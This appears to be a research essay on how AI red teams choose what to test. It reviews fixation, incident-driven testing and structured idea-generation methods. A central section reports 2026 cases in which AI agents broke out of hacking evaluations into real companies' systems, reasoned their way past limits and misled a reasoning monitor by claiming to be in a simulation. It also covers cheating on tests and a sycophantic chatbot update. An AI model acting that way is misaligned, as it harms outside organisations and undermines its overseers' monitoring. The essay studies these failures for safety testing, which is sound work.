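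The experiment did not include a group with no target, so it can't show whether a target of eight led people to find more hazards or a target of two led them to find fewer. In a pilot, four people who saw no number found an average of 2.5 hazards per job. The low-target group found about 2.8 and the high-target group about 3.9, which suggests that the difference came mostly from the high target raising the count, but four people are too few to confirm this.

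This study did not test whether past cases narrow a search, since the students did not read about any accidents and a target of eight doesn't suggest where to look. The result is still useful to someone organising a red team. The raters counted distinct hazards, which is close to measuring coverage, and telling people to expect more hazards made them find more. Fleming and England advise great caution about using such numbers in real risk assessments, since a low one could lead people to miss hazards.

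Experience seems to help people identify risks, though the evidence is mixed. Fleming and England cite a study in which parents who spent more time with toddlers identified more of the childcare hazards they were shown than healthcare and day-care workers did, but still fewer than half. Research by Maytorena and colleagues on project risks suggests that experience matters much less than people generally presume, and that training and the way people search for information matter more.

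Emmons, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2018) cite that research in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* and recommend looking at past cases. Their 11-step checklist for aerospace projects includes steps in which teams use data from earlier projects to search for risks. People who consider only their own project's plans tend to be too optimistic, and records of comparable projects can show them what usually goes wrong. The checklist also calls for several methods and points of view, to further guard against optimism and a focus on only one's own project.

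The evidence for the checklist is a survey of how valuable experts thought it was. Most had worked in aerospace for at least 25 years, so their approval is some evidence of its value, but the survey did not test whether teams that use the checklist find more risks. The advice may not conflict with the design experiments. Records of many ordinary projects will contain dull failures as well as striking ones, while someone who sees one drawing or one news story has only one idea to build on.

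### Would the effects survive in a working red team?

None of these experiments tested red teamers. The closest evidence from AI is Yu and colleagues' study of people writing jailbreaks, but its experts had chosen what they read and may have differed from the novices in other ways. Red teams also work under conditions that might weaken the effects of known examples.

A red team may have time to put a problem aside and come back to it later. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) reviewed experiments on such breaks and found that they helped on the whole, and helped most with tasks that have many possible answers. Thinking of attacks is that sort of task, so a tester who is stuck on a familiar idea may have a different one two days later. A thirty-minute exercise, the shortest that Feffer and colleagues found, leaves little time for a break. In a longer exercise,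 testers will also hear about their colleagues' successes, which give them more examples to copy.

A red team also gets feedback, whereas the students who judged the car diagram never learned how wrong they were. A tester whose favourite attack keeps failing has a reason to try something else, but feedback can take a long time to correct a strong expectation. In the earlier example, a bank had 60 hours to test its chatbot for leaks and false loan advice. After reading about a rival's leak, the team put the probability of a leak at 0.9 and of false advice at 0.1.

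Suppose the team always tests whichever failure it currently thinks more likely. Its belief in a leak after *h* hours of finding nothing is:

0.9*e*^(−0.05*h*) / (0.1 + 0.9*e*^(−0.05*h*))

After 60 hours this is still about 31%, above the team's 10% estimate for false advice, so the team never switches. If it had started with the correct probabilities, 0.6 for leaks and 0.3 for false advice, it would have switched after about 25 hours. Feedback would correct the team's mistake after about 88 hours, but the team has only 60. If the team finds a leak early, it can move to false advice at once, though it may stay to look for more leaks, as professional hackers often do after a success.

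Finally, many red teamers are paid to find failures that nobody has found before. This gives them a reason to avoid known attacks, as the manager in Ren and colleagues' study told his testers to do. Money helps less if people don't realise that they are overlooking something. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people answered factual questions and gave the odds that they were right. In one experiment, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. The researchers then offered some participants a bet that would pay off only if their odds were realistic. Most were eager to play and lost considerable sums, which the researchers later gave back. A red teamer may be less overconfident about her list of attacks than those people were about facts. But if she believes the list is complete, a bonus for new failures gives her no reason to keep looking.

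The effect of pay also depends on what the employer counts as new. If the employer pays for each attack that works, a tester can earn more by rewording a familiar attack than by spending a week looking for a type of failure that the system may not have.

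## How publicised AI failures have changed what is tested

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. Other developers and evaluators checked their records, wrote new tests or paused testing. They have published far more about what they added than about anything they gave up.

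### How incidents reach testers

Testers hear about failures from the news, colleagues and developers' reports, and they can also search public collections. The AI Incident Database gathers cases that people submit, mostly with news articles as evidence. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. ATLAS is more useful to a team whose threat model includes an attacker than to one worried about a chatbot giving ordinary users bad advice.

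The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that draws on press articles and uses AI to write summaries. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, covers break-ins at three organisations between April and July and attributes them to misconfigured test environments. Anthropic had given a similar explanation in July, but by 10 September it had reported a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. A tester relying on the OECD entry would have good reason to check network settings, but much less reason to test what a model does once it is online.

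News reports can also conflate separate incidents. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links the Hugging Face breach to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for developers. But OpenAI (2026) had stated on 4 August that its incident at Irregular was separate. The difference matters to testers because in the Hugging Face breach OpenAI's models got around the controls in OpenAI's own test environment, whereas Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake.

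A failure can appear in a collection only after people notice it and make it public. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company had managed to contact two of the three breached organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. A failure that someone notices may still not reach the right people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity.

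Companies also decide which failures to announce. Irregular told Google in late July that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Google made sure the three companies knew but did not announce the breaches publicly, on the grounds that the model had not damaged the companies. It confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. A list of incidents compiled from public sources in August would have omitted them.

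These filters can make the rarer of two kinds of failure look more common. Suppose AI systems commit 50 break-ins and give 5,000 pieces of harmful advice in a year. People notice 40% of the break-ins and disclose half of those, and a database records half of the disclosed cases, which gives 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 entries. If the figures for harmful advice are 5%, 10% and 10%, the database gets 5,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.5 entries. It would contain twice as many break-ins, although harmful advice was 100 times as common. The percentages are invented, but bad advice probably does go unrecorded more often than break-ins, since the person who follows it may never learn that it was wrong. Near misses and failures that a company fixes before release also tend to go unrecorded.

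### From one disclosure to 481 million transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six test runs. In each run, the model's task in Irregular's test was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

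In this narrow review, Anthropic looked for evidence that its models could reach the internet from environments that should have been sealed, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, writing for Bloomberg, quote Gregory Allen, a former US defence official: "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." He added that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

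News of the problem also spread through Irregular, a company the laboratories had in common. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. It told Google at about the same time. Meta has also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, discovered its incidents by watching its tests as they ran, so it did not need a similar incident elsewhere to know where to look. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it started an evaluation in which it deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. It eventually identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond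 the agreed limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model.

To speed up its review, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. The agent missed a set in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The set contained the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

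The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, its own red team's work and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The first review found one incident for every 47,000 transcripts, and the wider search found one for every 120 million, so the first was roughly 2,500 times as productive. This strongly supports starting close to a known incident when looking for more failures of the same kind. It isn't evidence about other kinds, because both searches looked for models that had reached the internet. Neither would have found a model that faked its results without going online.

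Outside reviewers also worked within limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs in late May. METR's later agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, so METR has a better chance of finding something nobody asked it to look for.

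### What the companies suspended and changed

At first, the breaches led to less testing of the cybersecurity skills involved. Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that both sets of evaluations had resumed, so the pause lasted at most 39 days. Irregular also paused the evaluations in which OpenAI's model had misbehaved.

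When Anthropic let its partners resume testing, it asked them to follow new rules. Test environments should have no internet access by default. Instructions should state which systems a model may attack, and software should monitor each test as it runs. Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment before the evaluation begins. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, had suggested much the same thing a month earlier in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR that BTPM published.

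Some of these rules remove the conditions in which the failures appeared. For example, partners must confirm that a task can be solved, because a stuck model may look for a way out. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks makes an evaluation safer, but testers then learn less about how models behave when they are stuck. To make up for this, Anthropic has put impossible tasks into a separate set of tests, which run on a simulated internet.

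Evaluators have not agreed on whether to test models on the real internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, and others think some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, for tests to show what the models can do. If most evaluators respond to the breaches by cutting their tests off from the internet, they could miss failures that occur only online. This gap would be hard to spot in a list of tests, because a test could keep its name after being taken offline.

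OpenAI paused some training of its latest models and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). It also created an evaluation that measures how readily a model will compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test. In some cases, models did so over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had not applied those protections in the test that went wrong.

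OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to make the software that monitors its models' written reasoning better at recognising that kind of behaviour. It then reported that its monitors were very effective at flagging activity related to the incident. A monitor is likely to do well on a case its developers have just studied, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar failure. OpenAI acknowledges that "future incidents may not resemble this one" and says its priority is to develop general methods.

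How a company explains a failure affects which tests it adds, because a company that blames only the test environment has little reason to change how it tests the model. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google did not consider the breaches a sign of misalignment, because Gemini stopped in all three cases. Google worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports a statement from Meta that its model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

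Anthropic started with a similar view. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. After further experiments, it decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness in pursuit of a task and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. If the company had kept its first explanation, it might have improved its network settings without changing its behavioural tests.

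### Tests built from the incidents

Anthropic now includes three kinds of scenario in its standard pre-release testing. The first gives the model a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the systems it has permission to attack. The second gives it an ordinary programming task that it cannot finish without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. The third imitates parts of the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows how often three models misbehaved.

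| Scenario | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise: took a severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Programming task: tried to get past the limits | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Imitation of the Hugging Face attack: attacked the company | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test that most closely imitated the most famous incident, the Hugging Face attack, found no failures in any of these models. The test could detect the behaviour, because a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The programming tasks were much less like the original incidents, yet they exposed failures in two of the three models. A red team that only re-enacted the Hugging Face attack would have concluded that Mythos 5 was safe in this respect. To find the failures, Anthropic had to work out what the incidents had in common and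 look for the same behaviour in other settings.

The percentages are rough. An AI auditor ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. The models also tended to take harmful actions when they thought the situation was fake, as it was in these tests. Anthropic does not know how often the same conditions would arise in ordinary use.

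Studying the incidents also exposed a weakness that nobody was looking for. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the transcript of the most serious break-in, by Mythos 5, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor had relied on that claim. Anthropic therefore found two different kinds of failure through one incident, a model attacking the wrong company and a monitor being misled by the model's reasoning.

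### What the system cards list

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes the model and reports test results. Comparing cards from before and after an incident is one way to see what changed in testing.

Anthropic's published hacking tests began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 exercises, and expanded as its models improved. The card for Mythos 5, which came out before the breaches became public, included two benchmarks that measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities. A model can do well on these benchmarks whether or not it respects limits. Earlier cards also described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness. For instance, one model talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical.

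Anthropic therefore knew about both kinds of behaviour before July. It had not tracked biased reasoning closely or measured it across training runs, and it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. The company writes that its testing before release now covers these incidents but "did not anticipate them". The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out after the breaches, reports that biased reasoning is less frequent in recent models than in older ones.

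These are all additions, and only dropped tests would show that the incidents had narrowed Anthropic's search. Its posts of 30 July and 31 August describe pauses but don't mention any test that it permanently dropped. This is weak evidence that it dropped none, because a company has much less reason to announce the end of a safety test than the start of one.

Comparing lists would not settle the question either. If one card lists 20 tests and the next lists 24, the developer may have added four, or added ten and dropped six. A test can also stay on the list while the team runs it less often or spends less time on the results. And developers drop some tests for good reasons. For example, a benchmark becomes less useful once every new model gets nearly full marks on it.

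### The chatbot that flattered its users

An earlier OpenAI failure allows a comparison over a longer period. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, an article about the company's review of the episode, explains how the sycophantic model passed testing. Trials comparing the new version with the old one gave positive results. Some expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were paying more attention to its tone and style, and nobody formally raised sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet incorporate the relevant research.

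Researchers had already studied sycophancy and OpenAI's staff had discussed it, but it had not become a test whose result could delay a release. The omission was therefore not mainly a failure of imagination. The same is partly true of biased reasoning at Anthropic. In both cases, the incident led the company to measure a problem it already knew about. The experiments on fixation study how people try to think of something new, so they are a poor guide to this effect.

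OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, reported no test for sycophancy. Its card for GPT-5, published a year later, had a section on it. This looks like a clear case of an incident leading to a new test.

OpenAI also dropped a test between the two cards. The GPT-4o card reported how persuasive the model's writing was, as part of OpenAI's assessment of catastrophic risks, but the GPT-5 card did not. The sycophancy incident could not have prompted this change, even though sycophancy and persuasion both concern a model's influence on people, because OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of catastrophic risks it tracks on 15 April 2025, ten days before it released the sycophantic update. A dropped test is evidence that an incident narrowed testing only if the decision to drop it came after the incident and had no better explanation.

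### Famous flaws in ordinary software

Software security has a longer record than AI of what happens after a vulnerability is widely publicised. In September 2014, a vulnerability called Shellshock became public in Bash, a program that runs commands on many Linux and Apple computers. Researchers examined the same code and found five more within about a week. In December 2021, the discovery of Log4Shell drew attention to Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. By the end of the month, Log4j's developers had published three more vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for Log4Shell.

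A famous flaw can also lead researchers to a class of weaknesses. Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploited the way processors save time by guessing what they will have to do next. Researchers looked for other ways to exploit such guesses and found several over the next year and a half, including Foreshadow and ZombieLoad.

These cases fit the observation in *Understanding Hackers' Work* that extra attention to an area where someone has found a bug often reveals more. But they don't prove that the famous code was the best place to look. Suppose researchers would find one vulnerability for every 200 hours spent on a program that has just been in the news, and one for every 100 hours spent on an obscure program. If they spend 1,000 hours on the famous program and 10 on the obscure one in the same month, they will find five vulnerabilities in the first and probably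 none in the second. The obscure program would yield twice as many per hour, but most people would conclude from these results that the famous one had more bugs. A fair comparison would require equal effort on both, or at least a record of the hours.

The events of 2014 also show how a sensible response can leave gaps. In April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Large technology companies took it as a sign that important free software in general, not just OpenSSL, was short of money, and they set up a fund to support it. The first three projects funded were OpenSSL, OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol. Bash was not among them, and Shellshock, a flaw that had been in its code since 1989, became public five months after Heartbleed.

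Applying any of this to AI red teams is an inference. Researchers can read Bash's source code to find parts that resemble the faulty one, but they cannot inspect a language model in the same way, so it is harder to tell which of its failures are related.

### Clustered failures and limited attention

The case for basing tests on past incidents is that failures have common causes. Four developers used the same outside tester, and models from all four reached real systems during its tests. A failure at one was a good reason to check the others, as with the two banks that shared a chatbot supplier. Anthropic's tests suggest that a tendency in the model can also be a common cause, since Mythos 5 pushed past limits in programming tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

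Anthropic looked for any model that had reached the internet when it should not have, not only for models that had got around a test's controls, as OpenAI's had. The narrower search would have missed Anthropic's own incidents, in which the connection had been open all along. How much a team learns from an incident therefore depends partly on how generally it describes what went wrong.

The case against following incidents too closely is that attention is limited. For example, in April 2026, before the breaches came to light, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security, because its models had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and its own staff were using many more autonomous agents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company now says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. This shows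 that a large, well-funded programme can overlook an area next to the ones it is trying to protect, but it does not show that publicity narrows a search, because no incident had prompted the effort.

New rules based on an incident may not even prevent the same behaviour. Anthropic now wants test instructions to tell models what they must not do. But according to Gallagher and colleagues, the American AI company Dreadnode found that leading models routinely cheat on hacking tests, and that telling them not to doesn't reliably stop them. A team could spend a lot of time rewriting its instructions without making its tests much safer.

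The bank's team in the earlier example had a fixed 60 hours, but a serious incident can increase the budget, so extra hours for one risk don't always come from tests of other risks. OpenAI says its response to the Hugging Face breach significantly delayed its research, which suggests that at least some of the effort came from building new models rather than from other safety tests. If the rival's leak had also persuaded the bank to pay for 90 hours, its team could have overreacted to the leak and still spent the full 23 hours testing for false loan advice.

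OpenAI and Anthropic could answer this question by comparing the hours their testers spent on each kind of failure before and after July, but neither has published these figures. If a team put off a test of dangerous medical advice in August to work on sandbox escapes, that test would not appear in an incident database, and a system card might still list it.

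## Whether structured idea generation finds more kinds of failure

A red team that doesn't want to base its attacks on the latest incident needs another way to come up with ideas. Many teams would start by calling out suggestions as a group. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised this technique in the 1950s as *brainstorming*. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

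### Why groups that talk produce fewer ideas

Researchers test this claim by comparing a talking group with a *nominal group*, whose members produce ideas alone. The researchers then pool the members' lists, counting each idea once. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block found that nominal groups of four produced nearly twice as many different ideas as talking groups of four. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

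Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. One possible cause was that people work less hard when nobody will know who contributed what. They asked 48 schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Talking groups produced 32 ideas on average when their members expected to be assessed individually, and 24 when they expected to be assessed as a group. But nominal groups produced 65 ideas even when their members expected to be assessed as a group.

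Fear of judgement was another possible explanation for the gap between talking and nominal groups. In the second experiment, 36 psychology students worked alone. Those who believed that judges were listening, or that other students would later watch a recording, produced about 26 ideas per topic, while the others produced about 47. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same threat of judgement into both kinds of group, the gap didn't change significantly.

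That left *production blocking*, which happens because only one person in a group can speak at a time. In the fourth experiment, some students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member of their group of four was talking.

| How the four students worked | Different ideas |
|---|---|
| Talked around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, took turns, could hear one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, took turns, could not hear one another | 46 |
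| Separate rooms, spoke whenever they liked | 103 |
| Worked alone in the ordinary way | 106 |

Having to wait for a turn roughly halved the number of ideas, even when the students couldn't hear each other. The groups around a table had time to spare, since they talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so waiting to express one may stop them from developing the next. Each figure in the table averages only three groups, but the difference between waiting and not waiting was too large to attribute to chance.

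Researchers who pooled the brainstorming experiments in 1991 confirmed that talking groups produced fewer and worse ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them down. The researchers thought social causes, such as fear of judgement, fitted this pattern better than production blocking, which is having to wait for a turn to speak. Stroebe and Diehl disputed their analysis. In their encyclopedia article *Group Creativity*, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) still call production blocking the most important cause.

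For a red team, the main weakness of these experiments is that they counted ideas, not kinds of ideas. A group that thought of 50 ways to teach foreign workers German would have scored 50, even though all of its ideas were of one kind. The experiments are good evidence that people produce more ideas when they don't have to take turns, but only weak evidence that they would think of more kinds of failure.

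### Writing ideas down before sharing them

The simplest remedy is to have everyone write a list alone, then read the pooled lists before writing again. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad, the loss disappears when people can write or type at the same time, and reading other people's ideas can then lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone.

It is less clear whether sharing ideas helps enough to beat simply pooling them. *Electronic Brainstorming* finds only weak evidence that groups typing into shared software do better than nominal groups, whose members work alone and then pool their ideas. It suggests that the software's advantages may be too small to make up the difference. *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming* agrees about small groups but argues that large ones do clearly better with the software. Most red teams are small, so on either view their members would lose little by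 working alone and merging their lists afterwards. Working alone first also keeps one tester's account of a news story from becoming everyone's starting point.

Choosing from the merged list may be the harder part. In *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), groups both generated and selected ideas. The nominal groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, than the talking groups, but the ideas they selected were no better. In several experiments that Rietzschel and Nijstad review, the ideas groups chose were only as good as the average idea on their lists, because people preferred ideas that looked feasible to original ones. A red team that picks its tests by vote could therefore generate an unusual attack hypothesis and then drop it. Reserving a few tests for ideas that only one person suggested would help.

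### Imagining that the project has already failed

In a *premortem*, which the American psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a leader tells the team to imagine that the project has gone ahead and failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has recorded them all, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan. For a chatbot, the leader might say, "It's six months after release and we've had to withdraw the product. Why?"

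Asking why something failed gives people permission to criticise a plan they are supposed to support. This might help most in organisations like those Ren and colleagues studied, where testers could tell which findings were unwelcome.

Advocates often claim that imagining a failure as certain makes people 30% better at identifying its causes. The claim goes back to an experiment Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, in which people explained imaginary events. People who had to treat the outcome as certain gave more reasons, and more of their reasons described specific events. Whether the outcome lay in the past or the future made much less difference. The experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct, since the events were invented.

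In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people review a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used alternatives such as listing its pros and cons. That is useful if the plan's owners are overconfident, but a team can lose confidence in a chatbot without thinking of any new way for it to fail. A premortem may also be especially prone to availability bias. If a rival had just withdrawn its chatbot for flattering users, many of the withdrawals the team imagined would probably involve flattery.

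### Working backwards from an attacker's goal

An *attack tree* has an attacker's goal at the top and ways of achieving it underneath. Suppose the goal is to see what someone else has watched on the film assistant's service. The attacker could log in as that person or trick the assistant into revealing the history. To trick the assistant, the attacker must learn the person's account name and find a question the assistant will answer. The tree marks these two steps as both required, and marks logging in and tricking the assistant as alternatives. The team keeps dividing steps until each is small enough to test.

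Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with *misuse cases*, diagrams that show an attacker's actions alongside the normal uses of a system. In two experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, everyone worked alone and used both methods, each on a different task and in varying order. People found more threats with attack trees, especially in the experiment where they weren't given a diagram of the system's normal uses. Participants liked the two methods about equally, and how much someone liked a method did not predict how well they did with it. Testers' enjoyment of a method may therefore be a poor reason for a red team to choose it.

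The tree helps find routes to a goal, but someone has to supply the goal. Even an excellent tree for stealing viewing histories covers only one class of failure. Unsuitable recommendations to children need a separate tree, and there may be no attacker whose goal could go at the top.

### Threat lists, cards and invented attackers

Microsoft's STRIDE gives a team six categories of threat in advance. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service (stopping others from using a system) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). The team first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system. It then checks which of the six threats could affect each part, works out how each could happen, and records what would prevent it.

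*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) measured how many valid threats 57 master's students found per hour using STRIDE, how many of their reported threats were wrong and how many real threats they missed. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, summarises the result as a moderately low rate of false alarms and a moderately high rate of missed threats. Missed threats are the bigger problem for coverage, because a team can discard a false alarm after testing it.

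High accuracy can hide this problem. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) mentions research by Stevens and colleagues on Center of Gravity, a method the military developed for strategy. The 25 practitioners who tried it produced very accurate results, but accuracy here means that the threats they listed were real, which doesn't show how many they missed.

The Software Engineering Institute also ran a comparison of three methods, which Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, describes. More than 250 people took part, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to a different system. One of the systems was an aircraft maintenance application and the other was a drone. Besides STRIDE, the researchers tested two methods that encourage people to think about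 attackers:

- *Security Cards*, from the University of Washington, are physical cards that prompt discussion of an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and of the effects on people.
- *Persona non Grata*, from DePaul University, has the team invent an unwelcome user and work out that person's motives, goals and skills, then the misuse these would lead to.

| Method | Teams | Threats the teams reported |
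|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Varied greatly from team to team |
| Security Cards | 23 | The most types overall, but also varied substantially |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrower range, with the most agreement between teams |

No method led teams to report most of the valid threats the researchers knew about, and with some methods no team found certain types of threat.

The researchers mainly measured how many of the threat types identified by professionals the other teams also found. Some methods led to many types that were not on the professionals' list, and Mead notes that these might have been mistakes or "just unusual". The difference matters a great deal to a red team, which wants to find unusual threats that are real. The researchers would have had to try the attacks to tell which were which.

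Consistency is also less valuable when several teams pool their results, because consistent teams can all miss the same threat. Suppose that with one method each team has a 30% chance of thinking of a certain threat, while a more consistent method never leads anyone to it. If five teams use the first method independently, the chance that at least one thinks of the threat is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Five teams that use the consistent method will all miss it. An organisation that can afford only one team has more reason to prefer consistency.

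Inventing attackers doesn't guarantee a variety of attacks either. Mead describes an exercise in which 108 students created personas for a drone system. In one diagram, an angry engineer, a bored pilot, a deceitful follower, a hacker who wants recognition and an activist all want to interfere with the leading drone. The diagram shows why a team should count targets and harms as well as personas, but it isn't evidence that the students' ideas were narrow, because the researchers drew it to group threats by target.

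Personas can also come directly from past incidents. Mead's example is Mike, a resentful former contractor who releases sewage into rivers by sending false radio commands to pumping stations. He is based on a man who did this in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. A persona like Mike helps a team understand how a disgruntled insider might behave, but if every persona is based on a famous criminal, the team will end up back at cases it already knows.

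Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, concludes that no single method is best. Her team combined Security Cards and personas in a hybrid method. Users, developers and security experts first brainstorm with the cards and are told not to exclude ideas that seem unlikely or illogical. They then remove the personas who are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack, and write out the remaining threats in detail. When the researchers tried the hybrid on a medium-sized project, they adapted it to what the project's managers wanted, and could draw no general conclusions about whether it worked. The pruning step deserves particular care because groups choose badly among their own ideas.

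### Giving each reviewer a different job

In *perspective-based reading*, reviewers read the same document from different points of view. For software requirements, one reviewer reads as the designer, another as the tester and a third as the future user. Each also has to produce something, such as a rough design, test cases or a page of the manual. Having to write a test for a vague requirement makes the vagueness obvious, where a casual reader would skip over it. Victor Basili and colleagues tested the method with professional developers at NASA in the 1990s.

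Laitenberger, El-Emam and Harbich compared this technique with an ordinary checklist in 2001. Sixty professional developers at Bosch Telecom looked for defects in code. Teams found more distinct defects with the perspectives than with the checklist, and each defect took less effort to find.

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin had thirty master's students read requirements documents as designers, testers or users, and found no significant difference between the roles in which defects they detected. This casts doubt on the idea that different points of view reveal different defects, although with ten students in each role, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, much of the benefit of assigning roles may have come from making reviewers do something with the document instead of just reading it.

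A red team could apply both ideas by giving each tester a role and a task to complete. A tester playing a parent, for example, might plan a family film night with the assistant and run into failures that the instruction "think about parents" might not bring to mind. These experiments concern conventional software documents, so the benefit to AI red teams is an inference.

### Instructions that spread testers out

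Google DeepMind's STAR, published in 2024, gave each human tester an instruction built from a template. Each instruction specified details such as which rule to get the model to break, what kind of task to use and, for some harms, which demographic group to target. By varying these details, the organisers could decide how many attacks went to each area of the risks they had mapped. They reported better coverage of those risks than with less structured approaches, and more detailed information about where the model failed, at no extra cost.

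A template for the film assistant might read: "As a [kind of user], ask about [subject] so that the assistant [breaks a rule]." With four kinds of user, six subjects and five rules, it would produce 120 instructions. Without it, testers might all choose to ask for spoilers about a popular series. With it, one of them would check whether a child asking about cartoons gets an unsuitable recommendation. But none of the instructions would test a rule that the template's designers had left out. STAR's developers likewise reported coverage of a space they had defined themselves.

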